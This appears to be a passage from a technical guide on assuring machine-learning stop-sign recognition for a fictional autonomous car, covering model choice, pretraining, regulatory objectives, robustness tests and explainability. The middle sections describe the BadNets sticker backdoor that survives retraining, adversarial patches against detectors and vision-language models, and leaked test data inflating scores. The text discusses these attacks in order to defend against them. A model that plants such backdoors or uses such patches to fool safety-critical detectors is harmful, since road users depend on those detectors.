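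More recent comparisons mostly confirm that a plain transformer is a poor choice for a small data set, but they also show that transformers now vary too much to be judged as a group. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* reports an accuracy of 79.17% for a hybrid transformer trained on half the data, compared with 37.66% for the base-sized Vision Transformer. The researchers designed the hybrid themselves and may have tuned it more carefully, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of over 40 percentage points.

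*Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (Vlachogiannis, 2025) compared pure, hierarchical and hybrid transformers with convolutional networks on photographs and chest X-rays. Transformers were competitive and in many cases better, and the hierarchical and hybrid types offered the best balance between accuracy and the amount of computation required. However, the literature review in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection, reports that compact transformers consistently do worse than fine-tuned convolutional networks on small and medium-sized medical data sets, especially where the answer depends on local detail.

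The features that identify a stop sign are mostly local, which favours a convolutional network, except perhaps when the sign is half hidden. The development log should name the exact model and its pretraining data, because the model family alone is not specific enough. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), for example, counts a detector as a transformer if any stage of it uses one, so a mostly convolutional network could be listed as a transformer.

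### Starting from a trained network

Most teams use transfer learning, in which they take a network already trained on one task and train it further on another. The early layers respond to edges and colours, which are useful for almost any image, so developers often freeze those layers and train only the later ones.

Pretraining can greatly change the learning curve. Suppose the fictional car's team starts from a pretrained network and its miss rates at the four data sizes fall to 4.4, 2.4, 1.4 and 0.9 per 1,000. The curve still flattens at 0.4, but the part of the miss rate that more data can remove is a quarter of what it was. The team now needs about 44,000 encounters to reach the limit instead of 711,000, and it already has 64,000. It can claim that pretraining makes the algorithm suitable for the data it has. The claim applies only to that starting point, so the pretrained weights are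 part of the learning algorithm, just like the loss function.

Paterson and colleagues propose transfer learning from an autonomous truck's network, because the driving scenes are similar enough for its weights to be close to the right ones. This should make training faster, but it doesn't let the team claim the old network's safety record. A truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's and sees signs from a different angle, so the truck's miss rate is weak evidence of the car's. SCSC allows considerable credit for earlier tests if they closely match the new use, and little otherwise. It also suggests keeping a minimum set of tests to run on every new version.

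Using a supplier's network also means relying on data that the team may never have seen. Whoever trained it made choices about relevance, balance and labels, and the team can't easily apply the four requirements in AMLAS to those choices afterwards. Testing only the final model is enough for ordinary weaknesses, which a good test set should reveal, but not for errors that the pretraining data hide from the tests.

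Leaked test images are the more mundane problem. The billions of internet images used to pretrain a network may include photographs from a public driving data set, or of the junctions where the team collected its verification data. Suppose 10% of the verification encounters are familiar and the recogniser misses none of them. If it misses 1.1 signs per 1,000 elsewhere, its overall rate is 0.99 per 1,000, and it passes a limit that it would fail on unfamiliar encounters alone. The team can reduce the risk by recording its verification data after the supplier released the network and by keeping them private. New recordings of an often photographed junction may still be familiar, so some should come from places with few pictures online.

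A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has deliberately trained into a network. SCSC notes that a few malicious training samples can be enough to create one, and expects an assurance argument to address backdoors in pretrained networks. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier that identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. After they retrained the network for another task, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. Normal tests would not reveal the backdoor, because the test signs don't have the sticker. Checksums, which SCSC suggests for data from outside parties, show that a file hasn't changed since the supplier published it, but not that the supplier's own data were clean. A team that can't trace the pretraining data might reasonably prefer a slightly worse network whose history it knows.

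### What EASA asks for when a model is reused

EASA requires an impact assessment before an applicant reuses a trained model (objective RU-01). The applicant compares the old and new tasks, operating conditions and performance requirements, and checks the documentation and the licence. Further duties depend on how the applicant uses the model.

An applicant that installs a supplier's model unchanged can skip LM-02, on selecting a model family. It can rely on the supplier's documentation for most of the other learning objectives up to LM-08 and for LM-11, on the stability of the learning algorithm. If the documentation is insufficient, the applicant must meet those objectives itself. It could find LM-11 impossible to meet, because that objective involves changing the training data and retraining, and the applicant may have neither the data nor the computers. The applicant must also analyse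 the model's functions (RU-02) and deactivate the unused ones (RU-03).

If the applicant trains the supplier's model further, all the learning objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 apply. Even a small amount of further training therefore restores the duty under LM-02 to set criteria for choosing the algorithm. This makes sense because the applicant is now running a learning algorithm of its own, but it could also tempt an applicant to leave an unsuitable model unchanged.

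For models that are already approved, EASA distinguishes four kinds of change. The objectives labelled IMP concern the version of the model that runs on the target hardware:

| What changes | Example for the fictional car | Data objectives to meet again | Learning objectives to meet again | Implementation objectives to meet again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The car moves to another city | DM-01 to DM-07 | LM-04 to LM-15 | IMP-02 to IMP-11 |
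| Application | The recogniser also has to find "give way" signs | DM-01 to DM-07 | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| Development environment | The team updates its training software | None | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| Inference platform | The car gets a new processor | None | None | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |

After any of these changes, the applicant must also confirm again that the data are appropriate (DM-08) and that the verification is complete (LM-16 and IMP-12).

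An applicant that moves to another city can keep its old criteria for choosing a model family, because LM-02 doesn't apply again. But LM-07-SL does, so the applicant has to account for the trade-off between bias and variance in that choice again, using the new city's data. EASA doesn't include a column for an applicant that keeps the city and the task but replaces a convolutional network with a transformer. The transformer would be a new model rather than a reused one, so it would presumably have to meet all the learning objectives. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* bases the agency's formal rulemaking on this issue of the concept paper, so similar duties may become binding.

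### Large pretrained models as detectors

By 2026, a team could also build its recogniser on a general-purpose vision model. The largest network in Meta's DINOv3 family, released in August 2025, has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. A developer can keep the network's parameters fixed and train a small detector on its outputs. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short phrase and marks every matching object in an image or video. Given the phrase "stop sign", it would provide the fictional car's team with a detector before they had labelled any images.

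With these models, the team's own training data matters less and its test data matters more. A team that uses such a detector without further training has no learning curve to extend. If the detector misses 3 signs in 1,000, the team can try another phrase, fine-tune the model or reject it. The team also cannot rule out leaks in a collection of more than a billion images just by reading a description of it.

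EASA's objective RU-03 is also hard to apply here. The team can fix the phrase so that nobody can ask the detector for bicycles, but it can't separately switch off what the network learned about bicycles, because that is spread over the same weights the network uses for stop signs. Fixing the phrase would probably have to count as deactivation.

Size is a practical obstacle. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter network take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the car needs 30 results a second. A team could instead use the large model to label its images and then train a small network on those labels. This is distillation again, and it turns the large model's mistakes into systematic label errors. If the large model always overlooks faded signs, the small one will learn to ignore them, and a majority vote among training examples will not help. If the team also uses the large model to label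 its verification data, the faded signs will be missing from those labels too, and verification will not reveal either model's mistake. People should therefore label the verification data independently, even if a model labels everything else.

### Synthetic data

When a data set lacks a condition, a team can generate images of it. Paterson and colleagues found that their example data contained too few samples of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. SCSC also mentions generating rare but important cases so that they appear more often in training. Synthetic images fill the gap in a completeness table, but they only help if the algorithm learns the same thing from synthetic rain as it would from real rain.

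Whether synthetic images of rain improve a model can depend on the model family. A decision tree that uses a few features, such as the share of red in a region, will benefit if the rendered colours are right, even if the raindrops look wrong. A convolutional network responds to fine texture, which is difficult to render convincingly, so it may learn features of rendered rain that real rain lacks. A network pretrained on many real photographs may need the synthetic images less, because its training data already included real rain. These are plausible expectations rather than established results. A benefit measured on one model family is weak evidence of a benefit on another, so a team that changes its algorithm should repeat the measurement.

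The team trains each candidate family with and without the synthetic images and tests all the models on real heavy rain. Statistical comparisons between the synthetic and real images can't replace this test. SCSC refers to cases in which training and test data differed statistically with no discernible effect on performance, and performance can also suffer when the data seem to match. For example, if the team adds synthetic rain only to pictures that contain a stop sign, any flexible algorithm may learn to treat rain streaks as evidence of a sign. The car would then brake in the rain where there is no sign, even if each image looked perfectly realistic. Adding the same rain to pictures without signs should prevent this.

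### Changing the data or the algorithm

When a model fails its tests, Paterson and colleagues suggest that the team analyse the conditions in which it failed, decide whether to change the robustness requirements, and then gather more data. This is the natural response, as data are usually easier to add than a new algorithm is to justify. It can also be very expensive and achieve nothing. The team can first look for signs of where the problem lies:

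| Observation | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model also misses many signs in its training data | Model family too simple, wrong labels or too few pixels | Check the labels and images, then change the algorithm |
| Few misses in training, many in testing, and the curve is still falling | Too little data for this algorithm | More data, or a pretrained network |
| Misses cluster in a condition with few training examples | Incomplete data | More examples of that condition |
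| Misses cluster in a condition with many training examples | Algorithm or sensor | Another model family or input size, then another sensor |

The causes can overlap, so a small experiment is worth running before a large one. Suppose the car misses 15 signs per 1,000 in heavy rain and the training data contain 1,000 rainy encounters. The team collects 1,000 more and trains again. If the rate falls to 11, more rain data will probably help, and the team can estimate how much. If it stays at 15 over several training runs and a large enough test, the team should try another model family on the same 2,000 encounters before collecting more.

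The amount of extra data needed can also decide whether to change the algorithm. The network that the team trained from scratch could have become suitable, since its curve flattened below the limit, but it needed another 6.5 million kilometres of driving, while the pretrained network needed none. The team should therefore change the algorithm unless it has a serious reason to distrust the supplier, such as training images whose source can't be traced. It then has to check all the conditions again, including those that caused no problems before, because the new network may miss different signs. It also needs new verification encounters, because the developers have used the old ones to decide what to change.

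## How different model families fail

If the fictional car's team replaces its algorithm, the new recogniser will probably miss different signs, even if it misses the same number. Objective COM3-2 of SCSC reads, "Typical errors are identified and protected against." SCSC acknowledges that engineers have much less experience of typical errors in learned algorithms than in ordinary safety software.

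SCSC traces errors to the data, the way individual steps combine into an algorithm, the supporting software library and the machine that runs the model. Incorrect library code can appear to work because training involves chance and success is judged statistically. In the machine, a stray particle can flip one bit of a stored weight. If the weight is an ordinary 32-bit number, flipping the wrong bit can change it from 0.01 to about 3 × 10³⁶. Networks that store each weight as an index into a table of values seem to tolerate random flips better, since a flipped index selects another ordinary weight.

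Most recognition errors have earlier causes, and Burton describes the sequence from cause to failure as a chain. Suppose the training images contain few faded stop signs (the cause), so the model learns to rely on the colour red (the insufficiency). The car then approaches a faded sign (the triggering condition), and the model misses it (the error). If nothing else in the car compensates, the car doesn't stop (the failure). Developers can break the chain early by changing the data or the algorithm, or late by adding something that catches the error. The choice of model family mainly affects the insufficiencies.

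### Texture, shape and background

Convolutional networks can recognise an object by its surface instead of its outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with 1,280 images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks sorted the images into 16 classes. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing to make the comparison with the networks fairer. Including control experiments, the study involved 97 people and 48,560 trials.

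Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape. The share was far lower for the networks: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The training data largely explain why convolutional networks rely on texture. A modified ResNet-50 restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so training can reach a low loss without using whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch-limited network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10%. They also trained a full ResNet-50 on the repainted images, without changing its architecture, and tested it on images that combined the shape of one class with the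 texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 81% matched the shape. This network also handled every distortion tested except blurring better than a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that images with conflicting cues force a network to choose between them. A network that chooses elephant skin over a cat's shape might still recognise the cat without any texture. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and compared how well people and networks still recognised the objects. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods or newer architectures substantially reduce this reliance. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on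 texture.

The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles imply, since both describe networks that use small parts of an object more than its whole outline. Suppressing cues is a more useful test for a safety argument than putting them in conflict, because paint fades and branches cover corners, but stop signs rarely have another object's texture. The fictional car's team could measure its miss rate on greyscale images, images with blurred lettering and images with one corner covered. If misses triple in greyscale, faded paint belongs on the list of triggering conditions.

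Switching to a transformer doesn't necessarily fix this. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares how well models recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, convolutional networks scored 32.49% and transformers 31.24%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Networks can also rely on the background. Burton lists accidental correlations in the training data as a cause of false positives. If nearly every stop sign in the training images stands beside a white line, the network can use the line as well as the octagon to reduce its loss. The recogniser may then miss a sign at roadworks, where there is no line, and report one at a junction that has only the line. The team can test for this by pasting the same sign into other scenes and erasing signs from their original scenes. A transformer can combine distant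 image patches from its first layer onward, which may help with half-hidden signs but could also make it easier to rely on the background.

### Small, hidden and unfamiliar objects

Many networks shrink the image in steps until one cell of the coarsest layer covers 32 × 32 pixels. A stop sign 80 metres away, about 16 pixels wide, fills a quarter of such a cell. Detectors usually also keep some finer layers, but small objects still provide little information.

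Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, measured how image damage affects the detection of small objects. One kind of damage was pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again. At severity 4 they shrank each side by a factor of 16, so a sign 16 pixels wide would shrink to one pixel and a sign 96 pixels wide to six. Accuracy fell less for objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than for those of at most 32 × 32. Stop signs were among the easiest classes to detect in pixelated photographs, but this gives little reassurance about the car, because the classes that were easiest to detect tended to be large in the photographs and may often have appeared alone.

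Pathak and colleagues also found that detectors performed well on images with fewer than three objects and got worse as the number rose. The amount of overlap between objects made hardly any difference, but they measured only overlap between labelled objects, so the result doesn't cover a sign behind an unlabelled branch.

Unfamiliar objects cause a different error, because many classifiers have no way to answer "none of these". They turn raw scores z into confidences with the softmax formula:

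pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The confidences always add up to 1 across the known classes. Suppose an unfamiliar red advertisement gets raw scores of 6 for "stop", 1 for "give way" and 1 for "no entry". The confidence in "stop" is then 98.7%, which means only that the advertisement resembles a stop sign more than it resembles the other two signs.

Burton wants confidence to match the actual chance of being right, so that detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Temperature scaling can bring confidence closer to this by dividing all the raw scores by a constant. With a constant of 2, the confidence in the advertisement drops to 86%. But the team sets the constant using familiar images, so the method offers no guarantee for unfamiliar ones. Separate detectors are needed to identify those.

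### Crafted changes

An attacker can also make a model misclassify an image with changes too slight for people to notice. This works partly because an image has so many input values. An HD frame has 6,220,800. If changing each one by 0.001 moves the wrong class's score by a millionth, an attacker who chooses the direction of every change to raise that score can raise it by 6.2 in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.0025. Real networks behave roughly this way for small changes, although they don't simply add up their inputs. Good results on random noise therefore don't show that a model can withstand an attack.

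An attacker on the street can't edit pixels inside the car, but could display a printed pattern. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared six object detectors with five compact vision-language models, which locate an object described in words. The researchers digitally added a patch crafted to fool the model to a person in each photograph. To separate the pattern's effect from that of covering part of the person, they counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch.

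The crafted patches made the detectors fail on 18% to 78% of these photographs and the vision-language models on 9% to 58%. Failure rates varied more within each family than between the families. Each model was tested with its own patch, so a low failure rate may partly reflect a weaker patch.

Some models returned no box, while others returned a box in the wrong place. One vision-language model's errors were almost always missing boxes on photographs like those used to make the patch, but mostly misplaced boxes on street scenes. Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes potentially more dangerous because the rest of the system can detect only a missing box. That is true if the system already has information that someone is there. But a car's stop-sign detector normally returns no box, so a missing box would not stand out either.

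### Early weather tests of detectors

By 2018, researchers were already testing detectors on images with simulated raindrops and other bad weather. A broader benchmark followed in 2019. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 kinds of damage, including snow, fog, blur and noise, to three public data sets at five levels of severity. They averaged the detector's score over all 75 combinations and divided it by its score on clean images. The scores are average precision (AP), with a looser rule for PASCAL VOC about how closely a box must fit. These are the results for Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector:

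| Data set | Clean AP | Damaged AP | Share kept | Share kept after adding repainted training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (simple photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% | 70% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | 59% |
| Cityscapes (streets, many small objects) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% | 47% |

The training method in the last column uses the same idea as the texture experiments. Michaelis and colleagues added a repainted copy of each image to the training set, which lowered AP on clean images by at most 1.7 points. None of the repainted copies contained artificial weather, so the improvement didn't come from training on the test conditions.

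The share of its clean score that a detector keeps on damaged images can be misleading when comparing algorithms. On COCO, Faster R-CNN with four different backbones (the part of a detector that turns the image into features) lost between 17.6 and 18.1 points. Hybrid Task Cascade, then the leading detector, lost 17.9 points, but it kept 65% of its score rather than 50% because its clean score was 50.6 rather than Faster R-CNN's 36.3. It did better on damaged images because it started from a higher score, so a team should report clean and damaged performance separately.

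Real conditions gave more mixed results. A detector trained only on clear-weather driving images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Michaelis and colleagues point out that images labelled "rainy" often showed only wet roads. A detector trained on daytime images dropped from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. In realistic artificial fog, the Cityscapes detector dropped from 36.4 to 18.7 at the highest density.

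The size of a change in the pixels poorly predicted how much it reduced performance. Fog changes almost every pixel but leaves edges in place, while scattered bright and dark specks change few pixels but severely reduce performance.

### Comparisons of newer detectors

Many newer detectors are open-vocabulary, meaning that the user types in the classes to look for. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* applies the same 15 types of damage to them. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) reports the best performance for transformer-based detectors such as Grounding DINO. Pathak and colleagues compared six open-vocabulary detectors in several versions and also found that transformers generally did better. Under pixelation on COCO, the detectors kept these shares of their clean scores:

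| Detector | Backbone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | Convolutional | 14–27% |
| RegionCLIP, before further training | Convolutional | 35–46% |
| RegionCLIP, after further training on COCO | Convolutional | 55–64% |
| GLEE, smallest version | Convolutional | 50–54% |
| GLIP, small version | Small transformer | 47–56% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO, small version | Small transformer | 58–61% |
| GLEE, two larger versions | Large transformer | 69–88% |

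The three GLEE versions are the most controlled comparison here because they share a framework and training method, but the two with transformer backbones are also much larger than the convolutional version. The convolutional version performs about as well as the small GLIP, and further training brings RegionCLIP to the level of the small transformers. Model size and training could therefore explain much of the transformers' advantage in this table.

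Studies disagree about how model size and data affect robustness. Pathak and colleagues found that larger detectors kept more of their performance, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.78, while the amount of pretraining data mattered little. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* concludes that size has no straightforward relationship with robustness but that the scale of the data has a significant effect. Both studies compare existing models that differ in many ways at once, so neither can isolate the effect of size or data.

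Further training can improve a detector's performance in a condition such as rain on one data set and reduce it on another. Pathak and colleagues trained a small GLIP detector on BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos. Its score on rainy BDD100K images rose from 41.7 to 71.0, but its score on rainy images from DAWN, another driving data set, fell from 40.5 to 36.4. Much of the improvement probably came from learning BDD100K's roads, cameras and labels rather than how to handle rain. A team that claims its detector is robust to rain should therefore also test it on rainy images from other data sets.

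Mentioning bad weather in the prompt probably won't help an open-vocabulary detector compensate for it. Pathak and colleagues tried descriptions that mentioned low resolution, but these made almost no difference because words could not restore the visual information that the damage had removed.

### Are transformers more robust?

Early comparisons often matched a transformer pretrained on a huge collection of images against a convolutional network trained on less data with an older recipe, and both differences can affect the result. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* describes how transformers overtook convolutional networks only as the pretraining set grew. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* reports that the older ResNet reaches similar accuracy when trained with modern methods. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) cites evidence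 that transformers cope well with hidden objects and unfamiliar settings, but this evidence comes from heavily pretrained models.

According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues (2021) compared two models of similar size, the transformer DeiT-S and the convolutional ResNet-50, both trained with the same settings and the same altered copies of images. The transformer's advantage against crafted attacks disappeared, but it still did better on damaged, unusual and repainted images. After further experiments, they attributed the remaining advantage to its attention layers.

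Other evidence also favours transformers on average. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds that transformers tend to rely more on coarse patterns, which survive disturbances better than fine detail does. The number of parameters did not explain the difference. But the best convolutional networks also used robust features, and the study describes EfficientNet as more robust than most of them.

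Transformers seem to have a modest advantage over convolutional networks on damaged and unusual images, at least in some matched comparisons, but no general advantage against attacks. This is a reason to include a transformer among the candidates, but not enough to reject a convolutional network that meets the limit in every condition.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out whether the model family itself causes a difference, a team has to keep everything else as equal as possible:

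| Hold fixed | What could otherwise explain the result |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and further training images | One model has already seen more fog |
| Altered copies and length of training | One model had a better recipe |
| Model size and computation | One model is simply larger |
| Input resolution | Small signs cover more pixels for one model |
| False positives per kilometre | One model finds more signs by reporting almost everything |
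| Effort spent on tuning | The team knows one family better |

The team should also repeat training with several random seeds and test on kinds of damage that neither model trained on. Some published comparisons only partly meet these conditions. For example, Liang and colleagues gave the detectors 640 × 640 pixel images and the vision-language models 448 × 448 pixel images, the resolution each was designed for.

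That choice is reasonable if the question is which finished product to use. The fictional car's team may be choosing between a transformer with excellent pretrained weights and a convolutional network without them. Removing the weights would allow a fairer comparison of the two families, but the team would be testing a transformer it doesn't plan to use. It should compare the complete learning algorithms it could run within the car's computing limits. It should record the result in the development log as evidence for the complete algorithm, not for the transformer family, because any advantage may come from the weights.

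### Measuring tolerance with DeepCert

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, provide a method for finding how much haze, contrast change or blur a classifier tolerates. For haze, DeepCert mixes each pixel value x with the haze colour c:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εc

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the haze colour remains. Haze multiplies every difference between pixels by 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.7 a brightness difference of 0.8 between the lettering and the background falls to 0.24.

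DeepCert adjusts contrast by changing each pixel value x to x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. At ε = 0.5, pixels darker than 0.25 turn black and pixels brighter than 0.75 turn white, which removes detail from shadows and highlights. DeepCert blurs an image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

DeepCert then searches for the level at which the classifier first gets an image wrong:

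1. It checks that the classifier gets the undamaged image right.
2. It tries ε = 0.5.
3. If the answer is still right, it continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.
4. It keeps halving the range until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps.

Repeating this for every test image shows how accuracy falls as the damage increases. Paterson and colleagues did this for six classifiers of German speed-limit signs, using 4,110 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. Two were convolutional networks, with accuracies of 98.8% (model 3A) and 98.4% (model 3B), a difference of about 16 images. Model 3A was more accurate through most of the haze range, but 3B overtook it at about ε = 0.7 and was also more accurate when contrast changed.

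Two simpler networks, models 2A and 2B, were even closer on clean images, with accuracies of 86.8% and 86.6%. Model 2A's accuracy fell so quickly in haze that other models overtook it at low haze levels. Model 2B performed relatively well in haze but poorly under contrast changes. The difference in clean accuracy amounts to about eight images, and a team that chose between the two models on that basis would ignore much larger differences in bad conditions.

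A standard model of uniform fog relates ε to road conditions. If fog removes light at rate β per metre, then ε = 1 − e^(−βd) for an object d metres away. In the densest fog that Michaelis and colleagues used (β = 0.02), ε is 0.33 at 20 metres and reaches 0.7 at about 60 metres, so model 3B would be better for signs beyond that distance and 3A for closer ones. A team can use this calculation to set a haze requirement from a visibility range and a stopping distance.

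Paterson and colleagues suggest switching between models as haze increases. This could improve accuracy, but the safety argument would also have to cover the haze sensor and the switching rule, and the team would have to test two models instead of one.

DeepCert's search can overlook failures because it assumes that an image misclassified at one perturbation level stays misclassified at higher levels. In a separate test on photographs of animals and vehicles, one classifier mistook a truck for a car at ε = 0.0723, recognised it again at 0.18 and failed again at 0.365. The search found only the failure at 0.365. A formal proof tool found the earlier one, which a team could also have caught by testing many evenly spaced levels.

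The same tests show that tolerance of tiny crafted changes doesn't predict tolerance of haze. For one speed-limit sign, two classifiers withstood crafted changes of the same size, but one tolerated haze up to ε = 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the classifier that was weaker against crafted changes tolerated more haze.

### From a list of errors to a safety claim

A list of known errors does not by itself show that the car is safe. The team also has to estimate how often each cause leads to a miss and how many of those misses the rest of the car catches. Burton calls the share that the car catches diagnostic coverage and requires a separate figure for each class of error. Suppose the fictional car compares its recogniser with a map of permanent stop signs:

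| Cause | Misses per 1,000 encounters | Share caught by the map | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain and blur | 2.0 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Sign partly hidden | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Temporary sign of an unfamiliar design | 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | 0.6 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Total | 4.0 | 75% | 1.0 |

The car just meets its limit of 1 miss in 1,000. Now suppose that, per 1,000 signs, another algorithm misses 5.0 in bad weather, 1.0 that are partly hidden, 0.1 that are temporary and 0.4 for unexplained reasons. It misses 6.5 signs in total, compared with 4.0 for the first algorithm, but the map reduces this to 0.9. The second algorithm is therefore more suitable for this car, even though it misses more signs. Without the map, the first algorithm would be more suitable, although neither would meet the limit.

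If the map caught none of the unexplained misses, the first algorithm would leave 1.3 misses per 1,000 and exceed the limit. The team should investigate each of these misses and add any new causes to the table. If it then examines 200 fresh misses and finds that the listed causes explain all of them, it can be 95% confident that unlisted causes account for less than about 1.5% of misses. This holds only for roads and weather like those in the test, so a summer test would provide little evidence about misses in snow.

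Burton suggests using radar to find pedestrians that a camera missed. Radar is less useful for stop signs because it can detect a metal plate but not what is printed on it. Some misses may have no effective countermeasure while the car is driving, and Burton concludes that the model then has to be better. False positives are often easier to filter, for example by rejecting objects that appear for a single frame or move implausibly fast. This can justify choosing an algorithm with fewer misses and more false positives, as long as the filter does not also remove real signs. If no combination of measures is enough, Burton says the team should reconsider its choice of learning technique.

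### When two networks fail together

A second network could also catch the first one's misses. If each network misses 1 sign in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same sign only 1 time in 10,000. But if 1 sign in 200 is too faded for either network to recognize, both miss at least 1 in 200, or at least fifty times as many.

Even models from different families are likely to share some failures when they are trained on the same data. They inherit the same annotation errors, and if the data contain no snow-covered signs, a transformer will be as unprepared for them as a convolutional network. Pathak and colleagues also found that detectors with similar backbones lost similar shares of their performance, with 3 exceptions in 23, even when they differed in pretraining and other components. Replacing everything except the backbone may therefore add little diversity, although the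 detectors may not have missed the same objects, since equal losses can come from different images.

The team can measure directly how often both networks miss the same sign. Suppose each network misses 200 signs in the same 20,000 encounters. If their failures were independent, they would share about 2 misses. If the team finds 90, the second network catches only 110 of the first one's 200 misses, a diagnostic coverage of 55%. The team should repeat the count in fog, at night and for half-hidden signs, because the two networks may almost always fail together in one of these conditions even if their average overlap is low.

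If the car stops whenever either network detects a sign, adding a second network also makes it brake for the false positives of both. A weaker network trained on other images, or one that uses another sensor, may therefore be more useful than the network with the second-highest score if it detects the signs that the first one misses.

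## Inspecting, verifying and monitoring the model

Two recognisers can miss the same number of stop signs and still differ in how easy they are to assure. A team may be able to inspect how one of them reaches its answers, prove that small disturbances can't change those answers, or tell during a drive when they are likely to be wrong. The learning algorithm largely determines which of these checks are possible, so they matter when choosing an algorithm.

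### Readable models and saliency maps

Objective COM3-3 of SCSC reads, "The algorithm's behaviour is explainable." SCSC warns that even many explanations of single outputs don't explain the algorithm's behaviour in general, because these models are usually non-linear. A team that understands why its recogniser found 500 particular signs can't infer what it will do with the next one. Explanations of single outputs are still valuable after a crash. SCSC suggests that developers practise for a crash by treating each unexpected result in testing as an incident and checking whether they recorded enough to reconstruct it.

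A small decision tree provides both kinds of explanation. An engineer can follow one image down its branch, or read the whole tree and list every combination of features that ends in "no sign". With a convolutional network, the engineer can repeat the arithmetic exactly but can't tell from millions of multiplications why the network gave its answer. Developers therefore often add an explanation afterwards. A common one for images is the saliency map, which in its simplest form measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change a class's score and colours the most influential pixels brightly.

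*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build readable models instead of explaining black-box ones. It treats an after-the-fact explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the team could use it and discard the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

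Agreement between the two models isn't enough either, because the second may reach the same answers from different features. Rudin gives the example of predicting re-arrest. Age and criminal history correlate with race in her data, so an explanation could use race to predict the original model's outputs well, even if the original never used race.

Another problem with saliency maps is that they show which pixels matter but not what the network does with them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose maps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She criticises researchers for publishing maps only for the correct class, which hides the problem.

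Saliency maps can still expose a fault. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, and she accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed this. If a map for the fictional car highlights the white line next to the stop sign, the team has good reason to investigate. But the team learns little from a map that highlights the sign, because a network that confuses "stop" with "no entry" could produce the same map. Saliency maps are therefore useful for debugging but are weak evidence that the recogniser meets its limit.

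### Whether readable models work on images

Rudin argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. But reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. In another example, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs.

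She also gives a general reason to expect this. Many different models often fit a finite data set almost equally well, and a large set of accurate models probably contains a simple one.

Rudin's evidence for simple models comes from tables in which every column means something, such as the number of earlier arrests. The green value of a single pixel has no such meaning. Rudin concedes that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that a short rule about pixels makes no sense, so she proposes keeping the network and making its last step readable.

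Prototype networks do this by finding parts of training images that are typical of each class. The score of class k for a new image is then a weighted sum:

score_k = Σ w_kj × (similarity of the best-matching part of the image to prototype j)

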